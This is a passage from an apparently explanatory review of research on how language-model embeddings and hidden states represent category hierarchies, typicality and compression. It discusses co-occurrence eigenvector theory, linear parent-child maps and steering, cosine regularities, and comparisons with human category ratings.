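| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, tree | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

Beyond parents and children, the average effect is small, but it varies a lot between pairs. Birds nest in trees, so writers presumably mention the two together much more often than you would expect from the last row.

Nava and Wyart tested whether the number of links stands in for something simpler, such as how specific the two words' closest shared category is. They compared only pairs whose closest shared category was at the same depth, and the average still fell with distance.

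### Why the eigenvectors follow the tree

Nava and Wyart illustrate their argument with a tree of seven words. "Organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If we use the fitted curve to fill in the table of M* values, we can use the tree's symmetry to find the table's eigenvectors.

Each of the other five words is equally far from "bird" and "fish". A pattern contrasting the two assigns 1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to everything else. In the weighted sum for "plant", "bird" contributes 0.048 and "fish" contributes −0.048, so the sum is 0, as it is for the other four words. The sum for "bird" is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, and for "fish" it is −1.80. These sums are 1.80 times the original numbers, so the pattern is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.80. The contrast between "flower" and "tree" works in the same way.

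Swapping the entire plant and animal branches also leaves every distance unchanged, so another eigenvector gives the two branches opposite numbers. These turn out to be 1 for "animal", 0.87 for "bird" and "fish", the negatives of these for the plants, and 0 for "organism". The weighted sum for "animal" is

1.967 + 2 × 0.572 × 0.87 − 0.166 − 2 × 0.048 × 0.87 = 2.71

so the split at the root has an eigenvalue of about 2.71.

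"Plant" and "animal" are two links apart, just like "bird" and "fish", so on their own they would also have an eigenvalue of 1.80. The rest comes from their descendants. "Bird" and "fish" are close to "animal" and far from "plant", so they reinforce the contrast. The complete list for the seven words is:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All words positive, with different values at each level | 3.47 |
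| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Three remaining patterns, which contrast words at different levels | 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 |

Nava and Wyart prove that the same order holds in larger trees if the tree is balanced, with the same number of children at every branching point, and the average M* is positive and falls with distance. Under these conditions, the largest eigenvalue belongs to a pattern in which every word has a positive value. The main eigenvalue of each split is at least as large as that of any split lower in the tree.

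The proof generalises the point about descendants. For each split, a small symmetric matrix determines the eigenvalues, and the matrix for a lower split is one corner of the matrix for a higher split. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix, while keeping it symmetric, cannot reduce its largest eigenvalue, so the higher split's largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the lower split's. This produces the hierarchical splitting geometry that Nava and Wyart predict. WordNet's branches are irregular, so the theorem describes them only approximately.

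### Tests in word2vec and Gemma

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart needed balanced trees of real words. They kept WordNet nouns that are single tokens in Gemma and assigned each word to one meaning, which left 11,735 words. They then sampled trees of 15 words, with three levels of splits, from this set. Only 21 words, including "organism" and "cognition", had enough descendants to serve as the root of such a tree. They sampled up to 5,000 trees for each root.

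They compared the predicted table of dot products with two measured tables. The first came from word2vec-style vectors, which they built from the eigenvectors of Wikipedia's M* table instead of training word2vec. The second came from Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors.

Individual eigenvectors are hard to compare. Because "flower against tree" and "bird against fish" have the same eigenvalue, any mixture of the two is an equally valid eigenvector, and a little noise determines which mixture appears in the data. Nava and Wyart therefore compare the spaces that the top k eigenvectors span:

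g(k) = (1/k) × Σ (uₐ · v_b)²

Here the u's are the top k measured eigenvectors, the v's are the top k predicted ones, and the sum is over all pairs of one u and one v. The score is 1 if both sets span the same space. For 15 words, a random set scores k/15 on average, or 0.2 when k is 3.

Word2vec and Gemma both scored well above this level across the roots, and well above two shuffled controls. One control re-paired words and vectors across the whole vocabulary. The stricter control only shuffled the 15 vectors within each tree, which preserves every similarity among the vectors but destroys their match with the hierarchy.

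A power law worked as well as an exponential, so the result does not depend much on the exact form of the curve. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 roots qualified, and most still exceeded the stricter control. The alignment also persisted when the team centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, whereas Park and colleagues' right angles did not. The alignment was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, but still above both controls.

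The controls rule out the vectors' overall spread as an explanation, but they are fairly easy to beat because any tendency for closely related words to have similar vectors will raise the score. A harder test would compare the tree with another arrangement of the same words, such as a few groups with no hierarchy.

### Right angles without a language model

Nava and Wyart also built vectors from the fitted curve alone, using WordNet distances instead of individual word counts, and repeated Park and colleagues' test of hierarchical orthogonality on them. As in Gemma, each parent's vector was nearly orthogonal to the difference between its child's vector and its own. Held-out members of a category scored higher on its vector than random words, although the scores varied more than Gemma's.

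The seven-word tree shows roughly how this happens. Averaging the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish" gives a category vector whose dot product is 0.947 with itself and 0.902 with the vector for "bird". The cosine between the category vector and the step from it to "bird" is therefore about −0.04, an angle of between 92 and 93 degrees.

But reproducing the right angles is weak evidence that co-occurrence explains a hierarchy in Gemma, because Golechha and colleagues' made-up letters give angles of exactly 90 degrees.

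The alignment of eigenvectors is stronger evidence because the theory predicts which words fall on opposite sides of each split and which splits have the larger eigenvalues. Shuffled vectors don't match these predictions. Nava and Wyart also fitted the two parameters of their curve to Wikipedia rather than to Gemma, the model they were testing.

### Months, years and stars

The hierarchy result belongs to a wider programme that derives the geometry of word vectors from symmetries in text. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues applied the approach to pairs such as "king" and "queen" in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues extended it to time and place in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), where they named hierarchy as a case still to be explained.

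The simplest example is the calendar. How often two month names occur together depends mainly on the time between the months, so shifting every month forward by one barely changes the co-occurrence table. The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are waves, and using the two slowest waves as coordinates places the months on a circle. The same circle appears in language models' representations. In the category tree, the corresponding symmetry is swapping branches.

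Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia table. The 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words carry the same information, because "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". The season affects the co-occurrences of so many words that deleting a few entries barely changes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

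Nava and Wyart did not try the equivalent deletion for categories. That test would show whether the tree depends on sentences that mention a category together with one of its members, such as "the robin is a small bird". If the tree remained without them, it would have to come from words like "nest" and "feathers", which occur near the names of many birds.

### What a simple model can explain

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to a language model but does not arise because it is useful. Their results support the weaker conclusion that co-occurrence is enough to produce this geometry in a simple model. Finding the geometry in Gemma is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchy, but the results do not show that Gemma arrives at it through co-occurrence alone. Usefulness and statistics are also not sharply separate explanations, since a model trained to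 predict text learns these statistics because they help it predict.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives some reason to expect the theory to carry over to transformers. It finds that concepts also emerge as principal components of the training statistics when a model learns to predict the next token. But a transformer combines information from the whole preceding text, which a table of word pairs cannot represent.

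In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured part of this difference. They averaged the attention from each token to every other token in a trained model, then used these averages to predict how a token's average vector changes from layer to layer. Predictions based on co-occurrence instead were less accurate. However, average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, and they suggest this is why word statistics seem to shape the geometry of real models so much.

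Gemma's unembedding vectors are a favourable test of the theory because they do not depend on context. The alignment may be weaker in the middle layers because representations there do depend on context, although the team tested those layers only on single words or names, with no surrounding sentence.

The theory also leaves out the variation between pairs at the same distance. Small variations barely change the patterns if their eigenvalues are far apart. In the seven-word tree, the eigenvalue of the root split differs from those of the lower splits by 0.91, so the contrast between plants and animals should be robust. But the eigenvalues of the lower splits differ from that of the next pattern by only 0.07, so modest variation could mix them.

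Excluding ambiguous words is a further restriction that may matter for the basic level. Common words tend to have more meanings than rare ones, so this filter could remove everyday names more often than technical ones.

### The world, human categories and text

The theory assumes that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. This may reflect how the world is organised. Robins and sparrows live in the same gardens and eat similar food, so descriptions of them are likely to mention some of the same things. Writers would produce this pattern even if they had no word for "bird".

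Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, counted how often the names of celestial objects occur together in four old star guides. Vectors built from these counts partly recovered the objects' positions in the sky, with an average cosine of 0.55 between the recovered and true directions. The guides describe neighbouring objects together, so the counts reflect the layout of the sky.

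Categories have no such independent map. People built WordNet, partly following the same scientific taxonomy that Wikipedia's editors use to sort animals and plants. The editors also write lists of birds and explain unfamiliar things by naming a broader category. Some of the correlation that Nava and Wyart measured may therefore come from both groups using the same classification. Repeating the measurement on novels or conversations would help show how much.

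Human categories also depend partly on the world and partly on what people know, which may be why "tree" was a basic-level category for the city students that Rosch and colleagues studied. The world and people's categories both shape what people write, and language models learn from that text.

A model's geometry can therefore both mirror human categories and reflect text statistics, because the model learns about the categories through those statistics. To show that a model has learned something specifically human, researchers would need cases where human categories differ from a plain taxonomy, such as the basic level.

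### No special middle level

Nava and Wyart's curve averages over links at every level, so the step from "animal" to "dog" has the same effect as the step from "dog" to "poodle". This averaging would hide any basic level in the text. M* also divides out word frequency, which produced much of the basic-level advantage in Rogers and McClelland's network.

A tree of 15 words shows what a basic level could look like. Suppose the superordinates are one unit from the root, as before, but the basic-level words are two units below them, and the subordinates only half a unit below those. "Dog" is then much closer to "poodle" than to "animal". Using the same curve, the main eigenvalues of the splits are:

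| Split | Equal steps | With a basic level |
|---|---|---|
| Between superordinates | 3.36 | 3.83 |
| Between basic-level categories | 2.71 | 3.76 |
| Between subordinates | 1.80 | 1.39 |

Broad splits come first in both columns, as they did in the toy world. The eigenvalues fall steadily with equal steps, but with a basic level the first two are almost equal and the third is far smaller.

Nava and Wyart's alignment score cannot detect this difference directly, because it compares only eigenvectors, not their eigenvalues. A more direct test would average M* separately for links above the basic level, such as "animal" to "dog", and links below it, such as "dog" to "poodle", using people's judgements to identify the basic word in each branch.

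## Hierarchy in the hidden layers

Two studies from 2026 looked for hierarchy in hidden states instead of unembedding vectors. Sakata and colleagues found that a linear rule could often recover an item's parent category from its hidden state in a middle layer, even in branches of the hierarchy not used to derive the rule. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, by a team at Dartmouth College, reports that at every layer the step from a parent's vector to its child's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. This is weaker evidence because the right angles may result from how the team calculated the parents' vectors.

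### A linear map from child to parent

To complete "Osaka is part of" with "Japan", a model has to get from its representation of the city to its representation of the country. Sakata and colleagues approximate this computation with a linear map:

R(s) = Ws + b

Here, s is the child's hidden state in a middle layer, and R(s) is the predicted hidden state of its parent in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the child's state comes from layer 12 and the parent's from layer 21. The method is called *Linear Hierarchical Encoding*.

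For a child with a long name, the study uses the state at the last token. In "Babe Ruth", the model has processed "Babe" when it reaches "Ruth", so the state at "Ruth" can represent the whole name. For a parent such as "Eastern Asia", the study averages the states of all the tokens in its name.

The map W records how much a slight change in each number in the child's state would change each number in the parent's state, averaged over eight examples. It is not fitted to the correct answers, as a classifier would be. Each domain and each step of the hierarchy has its own map, so the map from cities to countries differs from the one from countries to regions.

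To get a concept vector for Japan, Sakata and colleagues run the map backwards from the model's hidden state for "Japan" and scale the result to length 1. Running a map backwards can magnify errors. For example, if a map divides one number in a state by 100, reversing it multiplies any error in that number by 100. They therefore keep only the directions that the map transmits most strongly.

Results were best with 128 directions kept in the smallest model and 256 in the largest, or 4% to 5% of the dimensions in a hidden state. Sakata and colleagues conclude that information about hierarchy occupies a subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions. However, the best number of directions also depends on when extra directions start to add more error than information, so it doesn't directly measure how many dimensions hierarchy needs.

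### Results on new branches

Sakata and colleagues tested four models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) on five domains, which ranged in size from 224 people to 27,971 places. They held out whole branches for testing. For example, they based the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is the proportion of children that the method assigned to the right parent. The last two columns show how often an edit to the hidden state changed the model's answer as intended, using two kinds of prompt:

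| Domain | Example | Accuracy | Steering, multiple-choice prompt | Steering, sentence prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| People | Lionel Messi, soccer player, athlete | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Organizations | Toyota, automotive company, company | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Organisms | Dolphin, Cetacea, mammal | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
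| Research topics | Information systems, computer science, physical sciences | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The maps can handle parents absent from their training data because computing the concept vector for a new country requires only that country's hidden state. An ordinary classifier cannot choose a label absent from its training data, so Sakata and colleagues trained a linear classifier on part of the test data. Its accuracy was still lower than the maps' in every domain, between 0.32 and 0.71. Simple averages of the children's hidden states did worse, at 0.27 to 0.53. These averages may be a weak baseline, because hidden states often vary much more in some directions than in others, and Sakata and colleagues describe no whitening to correct for this.

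These scores measure how easily knowledge can be read from the models, not how much knowledge the models contain, because Sakata and colleagues kept only the links that each model could already identify in a multiple-choice question. The scores are also averages over all levels, and choosing among a few continents is easier than choosing among dozens of countries.

Because each map works separately, their outputs may not form a consistent tree. For the Chinese city of Leping, the maps gave "India" as the country but "Eastern Asia" as the region. They correctly placed "dolphin" in Cetacea, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but then gave "fish" instead of "mammal". Sobotka and colleagues, by contrast, recovered an entire invented tree by clustering hidden states.

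### Transfer between domains

A map from one domain often identified the right parents in another, but steering with it worked much less well, and almost never for some pairs of domains. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the information needed to identify a parent is partly shared between domains, while the features that affect the model's predictions are mostly specific to each domain.

Similarity between hidden states could also explain the accuracy. Even with a map from another domain, the concept vector for Japan is computed from the model's hidden state for "Japan". That state is probably more similar to the state for "Osaka" than to the state for "Cairo", and any map that roughly preserves such similarities will give the right parent. Testing a map for an unrelated relation, such as the one between musicians and their instruments, would show how much of the accuracy depends on hierarchy.

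Sakata and colleagues also compared the directions that different maps use, using the overlap score that Nava and Wyart applied to eigenvectors. Two random sets of 160 directions among 4,096 would score about 0.04, and two identical sets would score 1. The overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them.

Their main result is that hierarchies nevertheless have a similar shape in every domain. To compare shapes, they imagine a ball growing around each concept vector and record the sizes at which separate clusters merge and loops form. The average distance between these records was 1.88 for two hierarchical domains, and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from sources such as film reviews and programming questions.

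This comparison does not isolate hierarchy, because the concept vectors had gone through the inverse map, averaging and scaling, while the nouns' vectors were unprocessed hidden states. A set of categories with no hierarchy, processed in the same way, would be a fairer control. In plots, the concept vectors also cluster by branch and then separate by depth within each branch, but vectors at different depths come from different maps, which could separate them even if the model did not.

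### Steering the answer

Sakata and colleagues try to change the model's answer for "Paris is part of" from "France" to "Germany" by subtracting the concept vector for France from the hidden state for "Paris" and adding the one for Germany, at every layer. They count the edit as a success if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, this kind of edit changed the model's category for Hank Aaron from baseball player to soccer player, but failed to change LeBron James from basketball player to tennis player.

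Success depended heavily on the prompt. Qwen3 14B had low scores with multiple-choice prompts, which led Sakata and colleagues to suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear. With plain-sentence prompts, however, its success rate rose from 0.28 to 0.78 for people and from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms. The success rate of simple averages also rose, from 0.10 to 0.70 for people in Llama 3.1 8B. The low scores are therefore poor evidence that Qwen3 14B represents hierarchy differently.

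The criterion is also lenient, since an edit can count as successful even if a third country becomes the most likely answer. Exchanging France for Germany shows that the model's answer depends on a country direction, but it doesn't show that the model connects countries to continents. A test of the hierarchy would change an Indian city's country to Japan and then ask the model for the city's region. If the answer changed from Southern to Eastern Asia, the edit would have affected the levels above country as well.

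### Cosines at every layer

The Dartmouth team tested whether separately trained models arrange concepts in the same way. They compared 25 vision models and 19 language models by rotating one model's vectors to match another's as closely as possible. After rotation, the steps from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average cosine of 0.91 between two language models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model. Untrained networks scored close to zero on a similar comparison, so the agreement must come from training.

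The team acknowledges that the language models' training data overlap, so the 0.91 may partly reflect shared text. The team also leaves open whether the shared arrangement matches human concepts.

To explain the agreement, the team looked at parents and children within each model. They took pairs from WordNet and, averaging over pairs and layers, found three regularities:

- The cosine between a child and its parent is about 0.72.
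- The cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child is about 0.
- The cosine between the steps from a parent to two of its children is about −0.30.

The last two could follow from averaging alone, because the team represents each concept by the average of its members. It is unclear from the description whether the average for "mammal" includes every kind of mammal in the data or only the items listed under "mammal" itself.

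The cosines fit the first reading better. The step is at right angles to the parent only if the parent's vector is about 0.72 times as long as the child's. If the two were equally long, a cosine of 0.72 between them would give the step a cosine of −0.37 with the parent instead of 0. Averaging would explain the shorter parent vectors, because it cancels differences between members. This is not proof, since a separate vector for "mammal" could be short for some other reason.

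### What averaging guarantees

Suppose a parent's vector p is the average of its k children's vectors, and uᵢ is the step from the parent to child i. The steps to all the children must add up to zero:

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ = 0

Taking the dot product of both sides with p still gives zero, so the average dot product between the parent and the steps to its children is zero. Unlike the earlier identity for nested lists, which needed word vectors of equal length and equal similarity, this one needs no assumption about the vectors.

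We can also take the dot product of the sum with itself. If every step has length L, this gives

0 = kL² + k(k − 1)L² × (average cosine between steps)

so the average cosine between two steps is −1/(k − 1). It is −1 for two children, −0.5 for three and −0.33 for four. The reported −0.30 is what we would expect from families of slightly more than four children.

The cosine of 0.72 between child and parent is more informative. If all the children's vectors have length 1 and every pair has a cosine of c, the cosine between a child and the average is √[(1 + (k − 1)c)/k]. This gives:

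| Family | Child with parent | Step with parent | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated children | 0.71 | 0 | −1 |
| Four unrelated children | 0.50 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Four children with a cosine of 0.36 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Reported averages | 0.72 | about 0 | about −0.30 |

Unrelated child vectors can match the first number or the last, but not both. If the parent vectors are averages of their children, siblings must be similar, with a typical cosine slightly under 0.4. This similarity comes from the model, while the right angle would appear even with random vectors.

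The same reasoning applies to the team's claim that orthogonality is a structural feature of the representation because it persists through all the layers. An average has these properties at any layer, so their persistence adds little support for the claim. The team also shows that values for individual pairs in Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B spread symmetrically around zero. Averaging explains why the spread is centred there, but not how wide it is. If the spread were narrow, all the children would score about equally on the parent's vector, so their scores could reflect little difference in typicality.

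### Changes from layer to layer

Other measures of hierarchy do vary between layers. Nava and Wyart's predicted geometry matched the middle layers less well than the unembedding vectors. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference using a test that needs no category labels. The test takes any four points, splits them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways, and adds the distances within the two pairs for each split. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest totals are equal. With "dog", "cat", "chair" and "table", for example, pairing the animals together and the furniture together gives a small total, and the other two splits give equal, larger ones.

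In ten models, the distances between hidden states usually fitted a tree less well in the middle layers and often much better in the final ones. The hidden states came from all the tokens in prompts such as mathematics and coding problems. Tokens in a prompt can form a hierarchy for reasons such as grammar, so the tree-like pattern need not involve categories.

### What each method can establish

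The cosine between two vectors depends on how the researcher constructed them, so we can interpret it only if we know the method. A linear map tested on new branches of the hierarchy largely avoids this problem, because no mathematical identity guarantees that it will predict the right country from a city's hidden state. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain the information in a simple form. Nava and Wyart cite related work in which linear transformations of hidden states recovered distances in WordNet.

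Neither method shows that the model uses the information. Steering comes closer, but a model might respond to an added vector without relying on that direction in ordinary use. Researchers can check this by removing the direction. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (*H-Probes*, 2026) trained linear probes to read depth and distance in a tree from models' hidden states while the models solved tree-navigation problems. The probes identified a small subspace, and removing it showed that the models needed it to perform well. The team found similar but weaker structure in mathematical reasoning. They did not test categories such as "animal" and "dog", where the same experiment would show whether a model needs the directions that Sakata and colleagues found.

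### Testing for a basic level

Neither of the two main studies compares superordinate, basic and subordinate categories. The Dartmouth team averages over pairs from all levels of WordNet. Sakata and colleagues report scores for each depth, adjusted for chance, but depth in their trees does not correspond to these psychological levels. Their trees use the scientific classification for organisms, so the category directly above "dolphin" is "Cetacea", a word few people use.

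A better analysis would start with basic-level names people chose for each branch, then check in each layer whether the average similarity between siblings jumps at that level.

The cosine between child and parent is a poor substitute because, as with nested word lists, it depends on how many children the parent has. When siblings have a cosine of 0.36 with each other, a child's cosine with the average of its family is 0.82 in a family of two and 0.63 in a family of twenty. A level with small families would therefore seem more tightly clustered than it is.

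Steering could provide a second measure if researchers recorded how large an edit it takes to move an item into a neighbouring category. Turning a dog into a cat should take a much larger edit than turning a poodle into a terrier, but only a slightly smaller one than turning an animal into a plant.

The wording of category names can also distort comparisons of hidden states. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) points out that many subordinate names are compounds, such as "sports car" and "electric car". Because both end in "car", their last-token states are likely to resemble each other and the state for "car", even if the model gives cars no special status. The resulting jump in similarity would look like evidence of a basic level. Comparing single-word subordinates, such as "poodle" and "robin", with equally common basic-level names would avoid this problem.

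## Model embeddings compared with human category ratings

WordNet lists the categories a word belongs to, but not how good an example it is of each one. Psychologists began collecting ratings of this in the 1970s, and Shani, LeCun and colleagues (2025) compared them with the vectors of more than 40 language models in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised 48 items in 8 categories from a 1973 study by Rosch, 552 items in 10 categories from her 1975 study, and 449 items in 18 categories from a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. They count 34 categories across the 1,049 items, although the totals for the three studies add up to 36.

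They found that the models' vectors roughly reproduce the boundaries of human categories but only weakly reflect typicality. They also concluded that models compress categories more efficiently than people do, but this conclusion does not follow from their measurements.

### Recovering the categories

The team grouped each model's word vectors using *k-means*. This method places K centres among the vectors, assigns each word to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its words' vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The team set K to the number of human categories in each study rather than estimating it from the vectors.

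*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) measures how well the resulting clusters match the human categories. Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing a word's cluster reduces our uncertainty about its category. Even random clusters reduce it slightly, so AMI corrects for chance:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (average entropy − expected MI)

Expected MI is the average MI for random clusters of the same sizes. Average entropy is the mean of the uncertainty about a word's category and the uncertainty about its cluster. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match at chance level.

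Suppose there are four birds and four pieces of furniture, and k-means puts one of the birds with the furniture. Before we know a word's cluster, we have 1 bit of uncertainty about its category. None remains if the word is in the cluster of three birds, but 0.72 bits remain if it is in the cluster of five words. The mutual information is therefore 1 − (5/8) × 0.72 = 0.55. Random clusters of three and five words would average 0.12, and the average entropy of the categories and clusters is 0.98, so AMI is (0.55 − 0.12)/(0.98 − 0.12) = 0.50, half the score of a perfect clustering.

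Shani and colleagues report scores of about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings, which they call *static*, and about 0.55 for hidden states at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018 with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, higher than models many times its size. Word2vec and GloVe, older programs that learn word vectors from co-occurrence, scored close to modern language models. This fits Nava and Wyart's finding that co-occurrence is enough to produce much of the geometry of categories.

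The exact scores are uncertain. An appendix to the revised paper lists static scores of only 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16 for BERT-large on the three sets of items, and scores below 0.10 for most of the newer models. The same table appeared in the first version, so it may come from an earlier form of the analysis. The gain from 0.45 to 0.55 may also be partly due to chance, because the best of about thirty layers tends to score higher than a single layer even if the layers are equally good.

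BERT does well in both sets of scores. It is an *encoder*, which uses the text on both sides of a word, whereas most recent models are *decoders*, which use only the text before it. In the few model families where the team could match the training data, encoders still did better than decoders.

Input embeddings may also put newer models at a disadvantage. Unlike word2vec, a language model may split an unusual word into tokens that mean little separately. Shani and colleagues argue that differences in splitting can't explain their results, because the models' vocabularies overlap substantially. However, overlapping vocabularies can all lack the less common words on Rosch's lists.

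### Typicality

To look for typicality effects in a model, such as a robin counting as a better bird than a penguin, Shani and colleagues calculated the cosine between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name. They then checked whether the items with higher cosines were the ones people had rated as more typical. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders agree perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. In the table, "best layer" means the layer whose clusters best matched the human categories:

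| Model | Rosch (1975), static | Rosch (1975), best layer | McCloskey and Glucksberg, static | McCloskey and Glucksberg, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.35 | – | 0.44 | – |
| GloVe | 0.33 | – | 0.35 | – |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Most of the other language models also had correlations below 0.2. Word2vec did better than all of them on these two lists, so the input vectors of a larger model trained on more text do not necessarily reflect typicality better.

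The low scores at the best layer may come partly from how the team chose that layer. Clusters are easiest to recover in layers where the members of a category are close together, so the differences between a robin and a penguin may be small there. Another layer might show typicality more clearly.

It is also unclear what the correlations measure, because the paper's text describes a comparison with the category's name, but its table captions describe one with the average of the category's members. These could give different results. "Furniture" often appears in sentences about shops and deliveries, so its vector may be far from the vector for "chair". A chair is a very typical piece of furniture, though, and its vector may be close to the average of the members.

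Studies that test models in other ways have found a closer match with people. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* tested typicality in Italian using *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. For pairs of items from the same category, it checked whether perplexity was lower for the more typical item. The models did well compared with earlier studies, especially when people had named one item much more readily than the other as an example of the category.

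*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived vectors from LLaMA3-70B that matched category structure more clearly than vectors from FastText, a successor to word2vec. The table shows the opposite ranking for a model of the same family and size. Low correlations for input embeddings are therefore weak evidence that a language model has not learned which birds are typical.

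### Compression and distortion

The claim about efficiency rests on a score that combines two costs:

L = complexity + β × distortion

complexity = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

Here N is the number of words, n is the number of words in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Complexity is the average number of bits it takes to specify a word's group. Distortion is the average squared distance between a word's vector and the centre of its group. The constant β sets the relative weight of complexity and distortion, and Shani and colleagues set it to 1. Lower scores are better.

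For a small example, suppose a model's vectors have just one number each: 0 for "robin", 1 for "sparrow", 5 for "penguin", 6 for "trout" and 7 for "salmon". These are the scores for four ways of grouping the words:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five words together | 0 | 7.76 | 7.76 |
| Three birds and two fish | 0.97 | 2.90 | 3.87 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin, trout and salmon | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 |
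| Each word alone | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |

K-means would choose the third grouping. It scores much better than the human categories, but only because the model puts the penguin near the fish. If "penguin" had the number 2 instead of 5, the human categories would score 1.47, and grouping the penguin with the fish would score 3.87.

Shani and colleagues' comparison works in the same way. They found that k-means clusters had lower L than human categories for most values of K, and took this to mean that models favour compression while people favour richer, more flexible concepts. The ICLR 2026 version of their paper, *From Tokens to Thoughts*, describes human representations as "inefficient" in its abstract.

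However, they measured the distortion of both groupings in the model's own vector space, and k-means works by reducing this distortion. For a given number of groups, we should expect k-means to beat any grouping that people made for other reasons, even if the vectors were random. The result shows that human categories are not the most compact way to divide a model's vectors, which we already know from AMI scores well below 1. The second measure, the entropy within each cluster, has the same problem because it also depends on the model's vectors.

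Complexity can also favour k-means. It depends only on group sizes and is highest when the groups are equal. Dividing 100 words into ten groups of ten gives a complexity of 3.32 bits, while one group of 91 and nine single words gives only 0.72. The sizes of the human categories reflect how many items Rosch put on each list, so they provide little evidence about how people compress information.

The two costs are also in different units. If we double every number in a model's vectors, the groups stay the same but distortion quadruples. With β fixed at 1, two models can therefore rank differently on L just because their vectors differ in length, unless the researcher first puts the vectors on a common scale.

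A lower L does not seem to indicate a better model, either. Across 13 models trained to follow instructions, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20). They also found more compression in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian than in English, which they attribute to the models having been trained on less text in those languages. By contrast, *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which measures compression differently, reports that a model's closeness to optimal compression predicts its performance.

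### Efficiency in a human space

Human categories look much more efficient when the distances between items come from people's judgments. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) used data from 65 Dutch speakers who had sorted 192 pictures of household containers into piles. The researchers treated two containers as similar if many people had put them in the same pile. Other people had named the same containers in Dutch or French.

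In this study, a set of names is efficient if no simpler set would let a listener identify the container the speaker means equally well. Among speakers who knew only one of the two languages, the inefficiency score was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French. The team also made 10,000 artificial versions of each language's naming system by shuffling which containers the names applied to. These averaged 0.29 for Dutch and 0.31 for French, and every one scored worse than the real system.

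The comparison favours people because the distances come from human judgements. But sorting and naming are separate tasks, so the result is less circular than scoring k-means on its own objective.

Colours allow a more even comparison, because researchers can take the distances between colours from a standard model of colour perception. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, asked language models to name colours in English and found that larger models trained to follow instructions named them more efficiently and more like people do. They then had models learn invented colour names from examples and used each model's answers as examples for the next round. Like people, the models gradually turned random naming systems into more efficient ones. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of systems seen in people, while the other models settled on systems that drew few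 distinctions. This is better evidence that some models simplify more than people do, but it concerns how they use names in a task, not the layout of their word vectors.

### Mostly superordinate categories

Most of the categories in the three human studies are superordinate, such as furniture, fruit and clothing. People usually name the members of these categories at the basic level, as chairs, oranges or dresses. "Bird" is an exception because it behaves like a basic-level category. The clustering scores therefore mainly show whether a model groups chairs with tables and oranges with apples.

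This choice of level also makes human categories look less compact. Members of a superordinate category such as "furniture" share few attributes, so we should expect them to be spread out in any space that reflects similarity. If the lists had contained kinds of chair and kinds of dog, the human categories would probably have had much lower distortion, and the gap between them and the k-means clusters might have been smaller.

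Shani and colleagues' study cannot show which level is privileged, because it has no matching set of basic-level categories with subordinate members. A suitable list might contain ten kinds each of chair, table, dog and bird. Researchers could increase the number of groups, K, from 1 and measure the distortion at each step. If a model has a basic level, distortion should fall steeply until K reaches 4 and slowly after that, because further groups would only separate members of the same category, such as one kind of chair from another.

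### Categories during training

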